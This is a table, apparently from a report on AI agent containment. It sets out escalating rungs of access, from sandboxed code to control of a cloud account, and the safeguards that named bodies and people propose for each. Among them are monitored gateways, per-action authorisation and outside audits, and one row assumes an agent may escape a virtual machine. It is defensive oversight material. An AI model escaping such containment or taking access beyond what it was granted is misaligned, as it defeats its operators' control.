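| Rung of access | Conditions proposed for granting it | Who proposes them |
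|---|---|---|
| 1. Code in a sandbox | No live internet during frontier training; an approved safety case for research jobs in which agents run | OpenAI |
| | Network access only to listed destinations, through a monitored gateway; single-use infrastructure where possible | NIST, NSA and CISA |
| 2. Root in a virtual machine | An assumption that the agent may escape, with separate network barriers around the machine | Dinaburg for the assumption; OpenAI for the barriers |
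| 3. Root on a physical host | A server that no other team or customer is using | Supporters of separate hardware |
| 4. Control of firmware or the BMC | Firmware that the operator can protect, check and restore | NIST, for computers in general |
| 5. Cluster-admin | Use only where a task specifically needs it | Kubernetes' documentation, for human administrators |
| | Authorisation at the moment of each high-impact action | The Forescout manager |
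| 6. Control of the cloud account | Separation of tests from production; rehearsed ways to revoke credentials and reverse changes | The Forescout manager, for capable agents in general |
| Any rung, for the most capable models | Approval by senior leaders before work starts or resumes | NIST, NSA and CISA; OpenAI, for frontier training |
| | Checks by outside evaluators or auditors | Amodei; the signatories of the White House accord; NIST, NSA and CISA |
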